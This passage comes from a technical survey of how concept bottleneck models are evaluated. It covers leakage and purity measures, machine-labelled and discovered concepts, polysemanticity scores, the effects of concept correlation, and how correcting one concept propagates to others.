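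The estimates fell as expected in nearly all settings, but their reliability depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, followed the expected trend most consistently. A small neural network did reasonably well when there was little noise. Random forests often gave negative estimates, although true mutual information cannot be negative, and their estimates hardly changed with the amount of leakage. A negative estimate means the second classifier did worse despite having more information, so it is a warning that the estimate has failed.

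This is a more direct validation than a correlation with interventions because the researchers knew which settings leaked more. However, they checked only whether the estimates changed in the right direction, not whether an estimate of 0.5 bits corresponded to a true leak of 0.5 bits. In a preliminary test with trained soft CBMs, also on artificial data, leakage fell as concept supervision increased, in line with the CTL results.

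### Variation-of-information purity

The purity score of Alshami and colleagues, the average gap between each true concept's best and second-best match, also uses information theory. It compares concepts by their variation of information, the uncertainty that remains about each of two variables when the other is known:

VI(cᵢ, ĉⱼ) = H(cᵢ | ĉⱼ) + H(ĉⱼ | cᵢ)

The variation of information (VI) is zero if each variable determines the other. Converting it to 1/(1 + VI) gives an agreement score that is 1 for a perfect match.

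Even a perfect model normally cannot reach a purity of 1. If two unrelated concepts are each present half the time, a correct hard CBM has an agreement of 1 with the right concept and 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33 with the wrong one, so its purity is 0.67. If each concept is present only 10% of the time, agreement with the wrong concept rises to 0.52 and purity falls to 0.48. These figures use bits, and natural logarithms would give different ones. An evaluator should therefore calculate the purity of the true labels on the same dataset and use it as the reference.

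On all three datasets, the hard models had higher purity than the soft ones and almost no CTL. The soft models leaked more, especially on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. Raising the weight on concept supervision reduced leakage on PartImageNet but made little difference on CUB. It also improved purity slightly, and every model had its highest purity at the largest weight tested.

The CTL results agree with the task accuracies reported earlier, in which soft models far exceeded what the true PartImageNet concepts allow. The purity results are weaker evidence against soft models. The term H(ĉⱼ | cᵢ) counts all variation in a learned value that the label does not explain, including noise that carries no information about anything else. Such noise lowers the purity of a soft value if the calculation keeps the value's many levels. Rounding the values first would remove this penalty, but it would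 also remove most of the leak.

Alshami and colleagues suggest that the soft models' high concept accuracy probably limited their leakage, but the evidence is mixed. Their soft models predicted the PartImageNet concepts almost perfectly and still leaked, as did the 3dshapes model.

### Information split between two concepts

CTL and ICL can both be zero when two concepts together reveal the answer. Suppose there are eight equally common species, one for each combination of black wings, a long beak and glossy feathers, so the three features are unrelated. The model has concepts only for the wings and the beak. Someone who knows the true values of both concepts can guess the species correctly half the time.

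Suppose the encoder also adds a small hidden digit to each concept value:

- The digit in "black wings" is *r*, which is 1 if the bird faces left. This happens half the time and has nothing to do with the species.
- The digit in "long beak" is *r* XOR *h*, where *h* is 1 if the feathers are glossy. It is 1 if exactly one of *r* and *h* is 1.

The wing digit alone gives no information about the feathers, and neither does the beak digit alone, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not the feathers are glossy. Each value therefore carries exactly as much information about the species as its true label does, so CTL is zero. The two values are also independent of each other, so ICL is zero. But anyone who compares the two digits can tell whether the feathers are glossy, and so identify the species every time.

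The measure of Makonnen and colleagues detects this leak because it uses all the values together. The true concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the species and the learned values remove it, so the leakage is 1 bit. The table compares this case with the OR example and with a model whose two hidden digits are random and unrelated:

| Model | Overall CTL | ICL | Leakage given all true concepts | Purity |
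|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure concepts, either task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| OR task, first value reveals the second | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Eight species, glossiness split between two values | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| Eight species, two random digits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Purity is equally low in the third and last rows, even though nothing leaks in the last row. Comparing task accuracy with the reference accuracy would also reveal the split leak, because the model identifies every species when the true concepts are enough to identify only half of them. Tests on the whole concept layer would reveal it too. For example, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* compares a model's accuracy using its own concepts with its accuracy using the true ones.

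A neural network could use this code, but a linear label predictor could not, because the meaning of one digit reverses depending on the other. A more flexible label predictor therefore removes one cause of leakage but can use leaks that CTL and ICL cannot detect. Whether ordinary training produces such codes is an open question, but the risk is greater if a model is trained to reduce these scores.

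### Training a model to reduce CTL

Moreau and colleagues train a model this way. They estimate a smooth distribution of each concept's values for every class, because nearest-neighbour counts change in jumps and are unsuitable for gradient-based training. The more these distributions differ, the more information the concept carries about the class. The training penalty is the squared difference between the information in the learned value and the information in its label, so it discourages too little information as well as too much.

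One example is the concept "athletic performance" in news articles. Early in training, its values differed between articles about food, music and technology, although none of these subjects has much to do with athletics. Later, as the penalty took effect and the concept predictions improved, the distributions for the three subjects nearly merged. Articles about sport should still score higher.

In an experiment that isolated the effect of the penalty, CTL fell from 0.279 to 0.075, while task accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. ICL also fell substantially, although the penalty did not target it. This is consistent with the researchers' finding that concepts with high CTL tended to have high ICL. Their label predictor adds separate contributions from each concept, so it could not have used the XOR code.

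One published score is implausible. An independently trained CBM has a CTL of 0.922 on one news dataset, while its seven other CTL scores, across four datasets and two model sizes, lie between 0.025 and 0.042. Its encoder was trained without the news category labels, and its ICL on the same dataset was only 0.004, so the value is more likely to be an error than a sign of severe leakage.

A low CTL is weak evidence of low leakage when the model was trained to lower CTL. The researchers therefore also corrected the concepts of four models on the news articles with images. Only the model trained with the penalty became steadily more accurate. The independent CBM's accuracy rose at first and then fell slightly, a label-free CBM's barely changed, and a model that used a temporary sidechannel during training became less accurate.

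## Judging concepts that have no trusted labels

Concept accuracy, impurity scores and leakage scores all compare a learned concept with its true label, so somebody has to label the images first. Many recent CBMs avoid this labeling in one of two ways.

Some concept bottleneck models use a vision-language model to label images for a list of concepts. These concepts have names from the start, so an evaluator can check them by labelling some images by hand.

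Other models use concepts discovered inside a trained network. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns many directions in the network's activations and reconstructs the activations for each image from only a few of them. Each direction serves as a concept, but someone has to name it by looking at the images that activate it most.

| Measure | Labels from a vision-language model | Discovered concepts |
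|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | Measures agreement with the labelling model | Undefined |
| Correcting concepts | Corrections repeat the labelling model's mistakes | No true values to supply |
| OIS, CTL and ICL | The baseline contains the labelling model's mistakes | No baseline |
| Counting and deleting concepts | Works | Works |

Some models combine the two approaches. De Santis and colleagues first discover and name their concepts, then show grids of 25 images to another model and ask it which images contain each concept. The middle column applies to these concepts because their labels are machine-made.

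### How well vision-language models label images

Debole and colleagues compared machine labels with expert ones on three datasets. Their version of 3dshapes has 42 concepts, and the task is to say whether the image shows a red pill. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has 39 concepts, and the task is to predict the person's recorded gender. CUB has its usual 112 concepts and 200 species.

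Three models did the labelling: CLIP, the object detector Grounding DINO, and LLaVA, which answers questions about images. In the table, precision is the share of a model's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the experts' labels that the model also assigned.

| Labelling model | 3dshapes, precision / recall | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
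| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

All three did worst on the simplest images. The researchers suspect that synthetic renderings are too unlike the photographs these models learned from. The figures for CLIP somewhat overstate its performance, because it produces scores instead of yes/no labels, and the researchers used some of the expert labels to convert the scores.

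High agreement does not prove that a labelling model detected the concept in the image. Debole and colleagues named the image's class in each prompt to LLaVA before asking whether the image contained the concept. LLaVA could therefore label a crow as having black wings because crows usually do, without using the image. Labels made this way contain information about the class, which CTL cannot detect because it is already in the baseline.

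Grounding DINO's near-perfect agreement on CUB may have a similar cause. VLG-CBM normally uses this detector to look for a concept only in images of classes assigned that concept. If the researchers kept that rule and took the assignments from CUB's species labels, there was little chance for the detector's labels to differ from those assignments.

### A leakage test that starts with the least relevant concepts

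The same study introduced a leakage test for comparing CBMs trained on expert and machine labels. A few concepts that have little to do with the answer should not predict it well, so if their learned values do, they contain something extra. The test has four steps:

1. Rank the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the task label, weakest first.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the task label from the true value of the first concept, and another to predict it from the learned value. Subtract the first classifier's F1 score from the second's. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is at most 1.)
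3. Repeat with the first two concepts, the first three, and so on up to all of them.
4. Set negative gaps to zero, average the gaps, and divide by 1 minus the average F1 of the true concepts.

Suppose a model has three concepts. As the test adds concepts, the true values give F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the learned values give 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85. The gaps are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.05. Step 4 changes the negative gap to 0, so the average gap is 0.133. The true values' average F1 score is 0.667, so the leakage score is 0.133 / (1 − 0.667) = 0.4.

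The test trains its own classifiers, so the result doesn't depend on how the CBM's label predictor was trained. It also doesn't need a list of irrelevant concepts, unlike earlier tests that restricted a model to such concepts. It needs true labels, so Debole and colleagues gave every model the experts' list of concepts.

In a check of the test on simulated concepts, random values scored 0.02 and noisy copies of the true values scored 0.001, as they should. Values that contained the answer scored between 0.58 and 0.96, depending on how much noise hid it. Concepts that were mixtures of each other scored about 0.6 at every mixing strength tested. But even in the weakest mixture, a concept's own value supplied only about a tenth of the variation, so the simulation doesn't show whether the test can detect mild mixing.

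The score can mislead in two ways. The researchers point out that a model whose concepts predict the answer badly will have small or negative gaps, and so a low score, even if it leaks. When the task is easy, the division in step 4 turns a small gain into a high score. If the true concepts average an F1 of 0.9, an average gain of 0.05 gives a leakage score of 0.5.

### Accurate answers from inaccurate concepts

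Debole and colleagues trained five kinds of model, with five runs of each on every dataset. One was an ordinary CBM with expert labels, and another was a simple CBM with LLaVA's labels. LaBo passes CLIP's similarity scores straight to the label predictor. LF-CBM trains a concept layer to reproduce such scores, and VLG-CBM trains one on Grounding DINO's labels. Each cell gives the task F1, the concept AUC and the leakage score:

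| Model | 3dshapes | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, expert labels | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.91 / 0.10 |
| CBM, LLaVA labels | 0.54 / 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.51 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.43 / 0.02 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.38 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| LF-CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.79 / 0.02 |

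On CelebA, every model without expert labels matched or beat the ordinary CBM at the task, but all of them had worse concepts. On 3dshapes, LF-CBM did nearly as well as the ordinary CBM at the task, but its concept AUC was 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the ordinary CBM.

The leakage scores should be read alongside the task results. VLG-CBM's score of 0.06 on 3dshapes is not a success, because its concepts hardly predict the answer. On CUB, LF-CBM identified species about as well as the ordinary CBM despite very poor concepts, so it must have used information other than the named features. Its leakage score is still only 0.01, because the majority vote makes the true labels on CUB almost impossible to beat.

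The concept AUCs are strange. The paper describes them as areas under the ROC curve, for which guessing gives 0.5. An average of 0.25 would mean that CLIP usually ranks birds without an attribute above birds with it, and that reversing its scores would give 0.75. Panousis and Marcos measured a ROC AUC of 0.565 for CLIP on bird attributes. The figures would make more sense as areas under a precision–recall curve, for which guessing gives roughly the concept's frequency. That frequency averages 0.12 on 3dshapes, where five of the 42 concepts are true in every image. Under either reading, the figures are useful for comparing models on the same dataset.

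The abstract concludes that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated, but the results support this only for leakage. Across the 15 averages in the table, the rank correlation between concept AUC and leakage is about 0.14. But across all 75 trained models, those with higher concept AUC usually had less entangled concepts (rank correlation of 0.86 with DCI disentanglement, where higher is better) and less impure ones (−0.76 with OIS, where lower is better).

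These correlations are less certain than they look, because the 75 models are five repeats of 15 combinations. The study also calculated disentanglement and OIS from the same table, which records how much a random forest relies on each learned concept to predict each true one. This version of OIS differs from the original, so its values can't be compared with those reported earlier.

Using the experts' list of concepts isolates the quality of the labels, but it doesn't test whether a method's own concepts are visible in the images. In their original form, LF-CBM, VLG-CBM and LaBo used 370, 723 and at least 2,000 concepts for CUB. Language models wrote those lists, which included concepts that no photograph of a bird can show, such as "a loud, harsh cry" and "a Mohs hardness of 10".

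A few expert labels help considerably. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian process to extend expert labels from a small share of the images to others that a vision-language model represents similarly. The resulting concepts were more accurate than those of CBMs that relied on a vision-language model alone, even with 1% of the data labelled. Evaluation also needs few labels. If a model predicts a concept correctly on 90% of 200 hand-labelled images, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, although a rare concept needs a sample with enough positive cases.

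### Naming discovered concepts

Hand-labelling is harder when nobody knows what a concept is supposed to mean. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, describe discovery as an approximation:

A ≈ U · Cᵀ

Each row of A holds a network's activations for one image, each column of C is a concept direction, and U records how much of each direction each image contains. The ImageNet model reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for the original network, and used an average of 21 of its 3,000 concepts per image.

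Those figures don't measure what the 3,000 concepts mean. The researchers say the method's main limitation is that concepts must be labeled by inspection. To save effort, they labeled concepts only for a case study of ten classes. For one misclassified photograph of a ray, one of the five concepts that contributed most to the predicted class was labeled with a question mark. The researchers could still test whether some concepts responded to the image features they seemed to represent. For example, removing the saw blade from a picture of a chainsaw lowered the score of the concept that seemed to represent the blade.

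*AnyBottle* (2026) reduces the number of concepts to inspect by adding them one at a time, choosing each to explain the model's remaining errors. A language model can also name concepts automatically. In *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (2026), one named visual concepts by summarising descriptions of the images that activated them most. GPT-5.4 then judged how well these names matched the names art historians had given. This method won 92% of comparisons, while three others won between 21% and 49%. The evidence relies on a language model's judgement, and the researchers call it preliminary.

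The same study asked art historians how much an artwork reflects each concept and how relevant the concept is to the work's style, because a concept can be visible in a work but irrelevant to its style.

### Whether a concept has one meaning or several

A name is useful only if the concept means one thing. Researchers call a concept polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things, such as wings and sails.

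Without trusted labels, nobody knows which images truly contain a concept, so Alshami and colleagues compute their semantic coherence score on the images in which the concept is active. As in the supervised version, the score is the average similarity between the image regions that the concept's attribution maps highlight.

Coherence does not distinguish a concept that mixes two meanings from a concept with one loose meaning. Suppose a concept's top 15 images show ten wings and five sails. Two images of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8, while a wing and a sail have a similarity of 0.2. Of the 105 pairs, 55 are of the same kind, so coherence (the mean pairwise similarity) is about 0.51. A concept whose 15 images all have a similarity of about 0.51 to each other gets the same score.

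The visual polysemanticity score (VPS) separates these cases by clustering the highlighted regions:

1. Take the 15 images with the highest values for the concept, and represent each highlighted region by a DINOv2 vector.
2. Sort the vectors into two clusters, then three, and so on up to six.
3. Calculate a silhouette score for each clustering. For one image, this is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other cluster.
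4. Call the concept polysemantic if its best silhouette score reaches a chosen threshold.

A model's VPS is the share of its concepts that are polysemantic. If distance is 1 minus similarity, the mixture of wings and sails has a silhouette score of (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75. The loose concept scores 0 no matter how the images are divided, because all the distances are equal.

Concept polysemantic entropy (CPE) uses words instead. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoE*, introduced it for ordinary image networks:

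1. A vision-language model describes each of the top image patches in short phrases.
2. A language model merges phrases that mean the same.
3. The score is the entropy of the phrases' frequencies, divided by the largest value possible for that number of phrases.

A score near 0 should indicate one meaning, and a score near 1 many equally common ones.

### Why the two scores disagree

Alshami and colleagues applied these measures to five models. DN-CBM, MSAE and CFM use sparse autoencoders. In the last two, these are of a nested type called Matryoshka, which learns concepts at several levels of detail. SALF-CBM scores named concepts at each position in the image using CLIP, and D-CBM clusters image segments. The results on 5,000 COCO photographs, with a silhouette threshold of 0.10, were:

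| Model | Polysemantic concepts (VPS) | Semantic coherence |
|---|---|---|
| CFM | 33% | 0.267 |
| D-CBM | 38% | 0.194 |
| MSAE | 39% | 0.349 |
| DN-CBM | 62% | 0.185 |
| SALF-CBM | 65% | 0.160 |

CFM and MSAE had the two lowest VPS values on CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, but on COCO, D-CBM came slightly ahead of MSAE. All five models scored as highly polysemantic on CPE, with CFM and MSAE among the worst.

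The researchers blame CPE, arguing that a single phrase can cover things that look different and that words can miss fine visual detail. CPE also needs a cut-off to decide which part of an image to describe, and the resulting masks can mislead the vision-language model.

Another reason is that the formula pads the list of phrases. When there are fewer distinct phrases than images, Yu and colleagues add dummy phrases, each with a count of one, until the numbers match. Suppose each of 15 patches gets one phrase. If all 15 phrases are "black wing", the calculation adds 14 dummies, and a concept with only one meaning scores 0.73. Eight "wing" phrases and seven "sail" phrases score 0.83, and 15 unrelated phrases score 1. Alshami and colleagues also used a padded version, which could explain why every model looked polysemantic.

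VPS has the opposite weakness. Its clustering always divides the images into at least two groups and keeps the best of up to five attempts. Chance differences alone can therefore produce a small positive silhouette score, which may be enough to count some concepts as polysemantic at a threshold of 0.10. Running the same procedure on random vectors drawn from a single cluster would show how often this happens.

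VPS also depends on the network that represents the regions. When either of two other networks replaced DINOv2, CFM and MSAE still had the lowest scores at thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10, but some rankings changed at higher thresholds.

### What people say about discovered concepts

One argument for VPS is that it agrees with earlier user studies, in which people found these models' concepts largely monosemantic. Those studies appeared in the models' own papers, and two of the benchmark's researchers also helped develop CFM. A direct comparison is more informative, so Alshami and colleagues asked 45 people to judge 60 concepts from highlighted image regions. Participants agreed with each other fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.698, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

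Their judgments had a rank correlation of 0.513 with VPS and 0.175 with CPE, but the researchers note that they did not establish a significant difference between the two. The published *p*-values raise a further doubt because they imply different sample sizes. A correlation of 0.513 with a *p*-value of 0.023 corresponds to about 20 data points, and one of 0.175 with a *p*-value of 0.002 to about 300.

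The study's design may explain this. It divided the concepts into three groups, which would give 20 concepts and, with 15 raters, 300 ratings per group. If the VPS figure uses averages for 20 concepts and the CPE figure uses 300 individual ratings, CPE was at a disadvantage, because individual ratings are noisier than averages. Until someone calculates both correlations on the same data, the study is modest evidence that VPS tracks human judgment and weak evidence that it does so better than CPE.

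### Dictionary disentanglement

The last measure looks only at the directions a sparse autoencoder has learned, which together form its dictionary. For each direction, dictionary disentanglement is 1 minus its average cosine similarity to the others, with negative similarities counted as zero:

DI(*i*) = 1 − average over *j* ≠ *i* of max(0, cos(*d*ᵢ, *d*ⱼ))

The model's score is the average over all directions. Suppose there are three directions in a plane: *d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (0.8, 0.6) and *d*₃ = (0, 1). The similarity is 0.8 between *d*₁ and *d*₂, 0.6 between *d*₂ and *d*₃, and 0 between *d*₁ and *d*₃.

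| Direction | Average similarity to the others | DI |
|---|---|---|
| *d*₁ | (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4 | 0.6 |
| *d*₂ | (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7 | 0.3 |
| *d*₃ | (0 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.3 | 0.7 |

The overall score is 0.53, and *d*₂ is the most redundant direction because it overlaps with both of the others.

All three sparse-autoencoder models scored close to 1, with CFM and MSAE slightly above DN-CBM. However, a large dictionary will nearly always score high. DN-CBM has 6,144 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, where two random directions are almost at right angles, so even a dictionary of random, meaningless directions would score about 0.986. If half of those directions were exact copies of the other half, the score would still be about 0.985, because each direction is compared with 6,143 others and only one of them is its copy. Checking each direction's highest similarity to any other would reveal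 the copies.

Alshami and colleagues describe the score as a check for geometric redundancy, not a measure of meaning. It also does not measure statistical dependence, which concerns how often two concepts are active in the same images. The angle between the concepts' directions is fixed once training ends. For the 100 birds described earlier, "black wings" and "black tail" could have directions at right angles and still have values with a correlation of 0.6. An evaluator can measure that correlation for discovered concepts too, but without true labels cannot tell how much of it comes from the birds and how much the model added.

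## What concept dependence does to interpretability

Impurity and leakage scores penalize any dependence that a model adds, but not dependence between the true labels. However, correlated labels can lead an encoder to learn the wrong feature, and some of the information a model adds to its concepts can be useful.

### Learning one shape in place of another

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, generated images in which they controlled how often two concepts appeared together. Each full dataset had 10,000 images of two to four objects. The six concepts were whether an image contained a cube, a sphere, a cylinder, a cone, a torus (a ring) or an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). Two of the shapes were correlated in the training images but none were correlated in the test images, so an encoder that used one shape to predict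 another would do badly on the test.

In the first experiment, the correlated shapes were the torus and the icosphere. The encoder recognised the torus equally well at every level of correlation, but its accuracy on the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9. With less training data, it fell at weaker correlations too. This makes sense, because the encoder can learn to tell the two shapes apart only from images that contain one without the other. If each shape is in half of the images and the correlation is 0.9, only 5% of all images contain exactly one of the two shapes.

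The researchers then made each of the 15 possible pairs perfectly correlated. Four of the results were:

| Correlated pair | Accuracy on the first shape | Accuracy on the second shape |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Cube and cone | 45.1% | 99.8% |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% |
| Sphere and icosphere | 72.5% | 72.0% |

In every pair, the encoder was at most 72% accurate on at least one of the shapes. No training method could reliably avoid this using the labels alone, because two concepts that always appear together have identical labels, and nothing in the data indicates which name belongs to which shape. The encoder usually learned the more distinctive of the two shapes, such as the torus or the cone.

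When cubes and cones were correlated, accuracy on cylinders also fell, to 80.7%, although cylinders were not correlated with either. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that the encoder no longer properly learned the visual features that cubes and cylinders share. Training a separate network for each concept restored accuracy on cylinders to about 99% but did not improve it on cubes.

Giving more weight to images that contain only one of the two shapes partly remedied this. At a correlation of 0.94, it raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6% when the other shape was the torus, and on the cube from 75.6% to 83.2% when the other shape was the cone. The method requires some such images, and the researchers tested it with only one correlated pair at a time.

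### Finding the problem without an uncorrelated test set

Real datasets rarely come with an uncorrelated test set, and a test set with the same correlations as the training data can hide an encoder's failure to learn a concept properly. One encoder in the study trained on half of the data with a correlation of 0.89. Its accuracy was good on test images with the same correlation, although it had not learned the icosphere properly.

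The researchers therefore propose splitting the test images for each pair of concepts into two groups: images where both concepts are present or both are absent, and images where only one is present. If an encoder uses the belly to predict "yellow underparts", it will do worse on the second group. On CUB, where 119 pairs had a correlation above 0.6, the accuracy gap between the groups was largest for the most strongly correlated pairs.

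The split needs enough images of both kinds. On a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 concepts, only 18 of the 903 concept pairs had any usable images in every category. The split can also mislead. It suggested that the encoder had learned the digit "1" on speed-limit and similar signs well and the digit "2" less well. But when the researchers edited the digits out of some images, removing the "1" hardly changed either concept's value, while removing the "2" changed both. They suspect that other correlated features were involved, which comparing two concepts cannot reveal.

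Later tests on birds also found encoders that relied on correlated features. When Bader and colleagues gave a bird an unusual colour, the independent CBM was more likely to predict the colour typical of the species than the one in the image.

An experiment with coloured digits seems to show the opposite. In *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) paired each handwritten digit with a colour and varied how often the two matched. As the match became more reliable, a CEM's concept accuracy, task accuracy and accuracy after corrections all rose. The researchers explain that the CEM could use the colour to help predict the digit.

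Heidemann and colleagues count this same behaviour as a failure. It improves accuracy as long as the colours keep matching the digits. But a person may think a high value for "digit 2" reflects the digit's shape when it actually reflects its colour.

### Whether models represent the relations between concepts

The main experiments in the same study asked whether a model's own representations reflect the relations between concepts. If grey wings and grey tails usually occur together, the researchers argue, a model should represent them similarly. They gave each concept one vector and compared four ways of obtaining it:

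- *CEM*: the average of the concept's vectors over all training images that show the concept.
- *TCAV*: a direction in an ordinary network's activations that separates images with the concept from images without it.
- *Concept2Vec*: a vector learned only from which concepts occur together, in the way that language software learns word vectors.
- *Label vectors*: the concept's true labels, written out as a list of zeros and ones with one entry for each training image.

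For each concept in CUB, the researchers found the three most similar concepts. *Stability* is the share of these three that stays the same when training starts from a different random seed. *Faithfulness* is the share that also has a similar effect on the predicted species.

| Vectors | Stability on CUB | Faithfulness on CUB |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| TCAV | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Concept2Vec | 0.29 | 0.41 |
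| Label vectors | 1.00 | 0.73 |

With 112 concepts, two random lists of three neighbours would overlap by 3/111, or about 0.03, so the nearest neighbours in two CEMs agreed no more than expected by chance. Even on the coloured digits, where each digit always had the same colour, the CEM vectors matched only 87% of concepts to their partners, while the other three methods matched all of them.

Raman and colleagues conclude that these models fail to capture known relations, but the scores are weaker evidence for this in CEMs than they appear. A CEM computes the vectors for each concept separately, and its training does not reward placing related concepts near each other. The label predictor can use a wing vector and a tail vector correctly, and the model's predictions for wings and tails could be correctly correlated, even if the distance between the vectors means nothing. The results do show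 that evaluators should not use distances between CEM vectors to judge which concepts are related.

The relations were useful when they came from the labels. After an expert had corrected some concepts, the researchers estimated each remaining concept from the most similar corrected ones. When they measured similarity with label vectors, these estimates raised a CEM's accuracy on CUB if the expert had corrected 20% to 80% of the concept groups. When they used the CEM's own vectors or TCAV's, the estimates lowered accuracy by up to 10%.

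### Spreading one correction to related concepts

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes CBMs as assuming that concepts are independent. More precisely, a standard CBM treats concepts as independent once the image is known. Its values for "black wings" and "black tail" can be strongly correlated across photographs, because both depend on the bird. But if an expert corrects the value for "black wings" in one photograph, the model's value for "black tail" stays the same.

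Correcting one concept without updating the others wastes information. If the model has missed the black wings because the photograph is dark, it has probably missed the black tail too. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* adds a step to existing models that updates the other concepts after each correction, using the statistical relations between them. The step raised both concept and task accuracy. Other designs build the relations into the model itself.

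An autoregressive CBM predicts the concepts in a fixed order and uses the earlier ones to predict the later ones. If the wings come before the tail, correcting the wings changes the prediction for the tail. Correcting the tail does not directly change the prediction for the wings, so the model has to approximate that update by sampling.

A stochastic CBM has no such order. It predicts an average score for each concept, together with a covariance matrix that describes how the scores vary together. Suppose the average scores are −1 for "black wings" and −0.5 for "black tail", each with a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6. If an expert reports that the wings are black, the model updates the tail in three steps:

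1. It moves the wing score as far towards "present" as a 99% confidence region allows, which is 2.58 standard deviations. The score rises from −1 to 1.58.
2. It moves the average tail score by the covariance divided by the wing variance, times the change in the wing score. The tail score rises by 0.6 × 2.58 = 1.55, from −0.5 to 1.05.
3. It draws samples of the tail's value from the updated distribution.

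A score of −0.5 corresponds to a probability of 38%, and a score of 1.05 to 74%. The model now predicts a black tail, although the expert mentioned only the wings.

Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, added a covariance matrix to an already trained CBM and left the rest of the model unchanged, which makes it a good test of what the relations between concepts contribute. They corrected the concepts in CUB one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged the task accuracy over all the steps. The average was 95.5% for the original CBM, 96.8% with the covariance matrix, and 96.7% for a stochastic CBM trained from scratch. Training the extra part took about 12 minutes, compared with over two hours for the stochastic CBM.

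Switching off the extra part restores the original model's predictions exactly. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that this could matter in medicine, where a regulator may have approved the original model. They tested the method only on CUB.

### Updating by typical combinations of concepts

The stochastic CBM's update is flawed because its size does not depend on how surprising the expert's answer is. If the model already gives black wings a score of 4, or a probability of 98%, the expert's confirmation adds almost no information. The model still raises the wing score by 2.58 standard deviations and the tail score by 1.55, as before.

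*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) replaces the covariance matrix with a set of typical combinations of concepts, called latent classes. Suppose there are only two classes. Black wings and a black tail each have a probability of 90% in the "mostly black" class and 10% in the "patterned" class. If a photograph is equally likely to belong to either class, the probability of a black tail is 50%. When an expert reports black wings, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the "mostly black" class from 50% to 90%, and the probability of a black tail becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

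If the photograph had instead indicated the "patterned" class with 99% confidence, the same report would have raised the probability of a black tail only from 11% to 17%. The size of the update therefore depends on how well the report fits the other evidence. The calculation gives the remaining concepts' probabilities exactly, without sampling.

The table gives the task accuracy averaged over all correction steps, with the most uncertain concepts first:

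| Model | Synthetic data | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 70.8% | 96.0% | 81.9% | 45.2% |
| Stochastic CBM, one covariance matrix | 74.9% | 97.6% | 82.5% | 47.6% |
| Stochastic CBM, a matrix for each image | 74.8% | 98.0% | 83.0% | 48.5% |
| Latent class CBM | 76.9% | 99.3% | 84.5% | 51.0% |

The models differed most in the early steps on CUB. After five corrections, the latent class CBM had an accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 87.5% for a stochastic CBM and 76.8% for a hard CBM.

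CUB probably exaggerates the benefit of spreading a correction to other concepts. Its labels were set by majority vote, so a few correct answers can nearly determine all the others. In nature, a bird with black wings may have an unusual tail, and spreading a correction from the wings to the tail could replace the correct tail value with the typical one.

Part of the gain also comes from training the latent class CBM's label predictor on the true concepts as well as the predicted ones. On CIFAR-10, giving a hard CBM the same training raised its average from 81.9% to 82.9%, which closes about two fifths of the gap. Comparing latent class CBMs with one class and with 200 classes isolates the effect of relations more cleanly, because a model with one class cannot represent any. The average rose from 83.0% with one class to 84.5% with 200 on CIFAR-10, and from 44.8% to 51.2% on CIFAR-100, so the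 relations themselves help.

They can also spread mistakes. When 20% of the answers on CUB were wrong and the models treated all of them as correct, the latent class CBM averaged 82.3%, slightly below the hard CBM's 83.0%. Giving the latent class CBM the error rate raised its average to 93.7%, because an answer that was inconsistent with the others then had little effect. In practice, somebody would have to estimate that rate.

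### Whether modelling dependence opens a leak

A model that links its concepts has more ways to pass on information about the answer, so the same paper tested for leakage in two ways. For the first test, the researcher shuffled the lists of concept labels between the training images and retrained each model. Each list stayed intact, so the labels for wings and tails were as correlated as before, but they were no longer related to the images.

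On CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, the latent class CBM and the hard CBM both scored 1.0%. A stochastic CBM scored 5.0%, which suggests a small leak, although its results varied between runs. The label-free CBM scored 65.3%, about the same as with the correct labels.

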